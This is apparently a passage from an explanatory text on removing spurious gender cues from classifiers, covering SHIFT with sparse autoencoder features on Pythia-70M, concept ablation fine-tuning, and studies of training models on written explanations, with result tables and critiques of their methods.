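*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduces SHIFT, a method that lets people correct a model without marking any text. It resembles *FIND*, where people could only keep or reject each feature, and a feature sometimes mixed a fault with real evidence. But SHIFT first tries to split the model's internal representations into features that each have a single meaning.

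A language model represents each token as a vector of numbers called activations. A single position in that vector, a neuron, often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢvᵢ

Here x is the activation vector, b is a constant vector, vᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. Most of the fᵢ are zero for any given token. Marks and colleagues trained these autoencoders for three places in every layer of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Each autoencoder has 64 times as many features as the activation vector has numbers, and together they have nearly 600,000. The sums miss between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations.

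The researchers then trained a linear classifier on Pythia's representations of short biographies to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly, whereas the cue in the toy example was right only 90% of the time. A test set with the same composition could not show whether the classifier had learned about professions or gender.

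SHIFT has four steps. The first estimates how much each feature matters to the classifier's accuracy, by comparing the loss with and without it:

effect = loss with fᵢ set to 0 − loss with fᵢ unchanged

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label. If switching off a feature lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the effect is ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. Measuring this exactly would take a separate run for every feature, so the researchers approximated it using integrated gradients with ten steps. Only 67 features had effects large enough to keep for inspection.

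In the second step, someone decides whether each feature is relevant to the task. The researchers did this themselves by looking at the passages of ordinary text that activated each feature most strongly, and at the words whose predicted probability changed most when they switched the feature off. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. The third step sets the irrelevant features to zero. The optional fourth step trains the edited classifier further on the original biographies.

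The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table gives the share of answers that matched the person's profession and the share that matched the profession associated with the person's gender in training. The last two columns can be calculated from these shares because the groups are the same size. For example, the original classifier's accuracy on female professors and male nurses is 61.9 − 87.4 + 50, or 24.5%.

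| Share of answers (%) | Match profession | Match gender | Correct, male professors and female nurses | Correct, female professors and male nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 92.8 | 84.2 |
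| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 98.7 | 52.3 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

Removing the features lowered accuracy by about seven points on the combinations found in training and raised it by 60 points on the others. Retraining on the same one-sided biographies then improved both, yet the classifier did not go back to relying on gender. Its overall accuracy equalled that of a classifier trained on balanced data.

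Human judgement also did as well on average as a procedure that used gender labels to remove the 55 features most responsible for predicting gender. The paper gives that procedure an accuracy of only 62.9% on its worst group, compared with 76.0% for human judgement. The 62.9% can't be right if the groups are equal in size, because another group would then need an accuracy above 100% to produce the reported average. Neurons were a poor substitute for features. Marks and colleagues could interpret almost none of them, and removing 55 neurons with the help of gender labels left much of the bias in place.

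These gains are much larger than highlights have produced on real reviews, but the fault was also much larger and easier to recognise. The researchers had planted it and judged the features themselves. They present SHIFT as usable even when nobody knows the unwanted signal in advance, but they did not test it with people unaware of the fault. In the dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues, such people often failed to reject a faulty model. Marks and colleagues also did not compare SHIFT with removing 55 features at random, or with deleting pronouns and first names from the biographies. Their results table does not show how much the results varied between runs.

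The choice of model also limits the evidence, since Pythia-70M is smaller than BERT. Applying SHIFT to a large model requires autoencoders for that model, which take a great deal of computation to train, and the annotator cannot edit anything they fail to capture. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still illustrates SHIFT with a profession classifier, from which a person might remove detectors of feminine pronouns.

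### Removing a direction during training

SHIFT edits a classifier that has already learned to use gender. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead removes chosen directions from the activations during fine-tuning. To remove a direction v of length 1 from an activation vector h, software subtracts the part of h that lies along v:

h − (h·v)v

If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Later layers no longer receive what the model encoded along v at that point, so training can't use it to lower the loss and the model has to rely on other evidence. This restricts the model more than a penalty on attributions does, because training can still increase that penalty if doing so lowers the label loss by more.

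How well the restriction works depends on which directions are chosen. If one direction encodes pronouns and another encodes first names, the model can still infer gender from names after the first is removed. Removing a direction that mixes gender with facts about nursing would also remove useful evidence. A person still has to recognise what a direction means, as in SHIFT.

### Explanations in sentences

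A written explanation can express things that a highlight can't. In the earlier inference example of the swimming dog, an annotator could write that a dog can't sleep while it swims, but highlighting "swims" and "sleeping" wouldn't show how the two words are related. However, teaching a model to write such explanations doesn't restrict which words determine its label.

Language models now write most of the explanations in such training sets. These explanations are cheap but contain no human judgement about which words matter. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write reasoning for 18 datasets, kept only the reasoning that led to the correct answer, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to write such reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose by more than 40 points on each of four sets of maths problems, but it fell by 9 points on recognising duplicate questions, one of many tasks on which the reasoning lowered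 accuracy. Tuning the training settings reduced that loss to about 5 points. On one set of product reviews, accuracy fell by less than one point.

The added length did not cause the drop in accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the reasoning with meaningless placeholders of the same length on three tasks, accuracy returned to about the level of training on labels alone. They also read 100 answers that the model trained on reasoning got wrong and the labels-only model got right. In 57 the reasoning was illogical, in 18 it missed the point, and in 23 it only restated the question. Only two contained reasoning that the final answer contradicted. One news item, about a computer company postponing a conference, belonged under science and technology, but the model's reasoning focused on the company's decisions and concluded that the topic was business.

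Another possible cause is that training gives the label too little weight. The usual loss averages over all the tokens a model has to produce, so if a label takes one token and its explanation takes 99, the label gets only 1% of the weight. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* tested a remedy that averages the label loss and the explanation loss separately, then adds the two. The experiments used Qwen1.5 models and Chinese datasets, with explanations from a commercial language model.

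The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, averaged 73.4 over five tasks with labels alone. Writing an explanation before the label lowered its score to 61.3 and writing one after the label lowered it to 68.1, while the separate losses raised it to 77.0. The seven-billion-parameter model scored 88.5 with labels alone and 80.0 when it learned to write the explanation first. The researchers suggest that small models lose accuracy because they analyse the whole text when a few key parts would be enough. Highlights mark such parts, so they might avoid this problem, but the researchers did not test them.

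On unseen tasks, the study's models trained on explanations rivalled models ten times their size. These gains come from a single run per setting, while the in-domain scores are averages of three runs.

### Explanations on unfamiliar inference data

Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest out-of-domain test in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*. They fine-tuned two models to give a label and an explanation, then tested them on 19 datasets from other sources. Nine were for natural language inference, six for fact-checking, and four for judging whether a summary was true to its source document.

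T5-Large and OLMo-7B were chosen partly because their pretraining data are public. With most large language models, outsiders can't check whether a test set was in the pretraining data. A test set from outside the fine-tuning domain may still have been used in pretraining, which makes any claim about out-of-domain performance harder to verify.

Each model was trained on either e-SNLI, which has explanations written by people, or e-FEVER, which consists of factual claims with evidence and has explanations generated by GPT-3. The table compares T5 trained on each full collection with OLMo trained on 128 examples per label.

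| Mean F1 score | T5, e-SNLI | T5, e-FEVER | OLMo, e-SNLI | OLMo, e-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 58.4 | 55.7 | 55.0 | 61.0 |
| Fact-checking | 55.6 | 58.4 | 55.2 | 64.2 |
| Summaries | 52.8 | 57.1 | 58.3 | 66.8 |
| All 19 datasets | 56.3 | 56.9 | 55.7 | 63.2 |

The best of these models learned from fewer than 400 examples, so adapting a larger pretrained model may take little annotation. But the best model was still far from reliable, since always predicting the most common label would have matched its accuracy on two of the 19 datasets and beaten it on two others.

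OLMo labelled out-of-domain examples better after training on e-FEVER than on e-SNLI, even though the human explanations in e-FEVER's training examples were rated lower (0.39 against 0.67 on the scale Yang and colleagues used). This doesn't show that poor explanations are harmless, because the texts differ too. Inputs in e-FEVER average 118 words, compared with 38 in e-SNLI, and its claims resemble those in the fact-checking tests. The study included no model trained on the same texts with labels alone, so the results don't show whether the explanations helped, harmed or made no difference.

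Yang and colleagues also report that models that predict labels more accurately tend to write better explanations. Part of this link comes from how they scored the explanations. The scoring model received the correct label along with each explanation, so an explanation that justified a wrong answer would tend to score badly even if it described the model's reasons well.

Yang and colleagues report that, in a 2022 experiment by Alexis Ross and colleagues, training a model to explain its answers made it more robust to spurious cues when there were few training examples. If that result holds for current models, it would matter most to developers who fine-tune on a few hundred texts.
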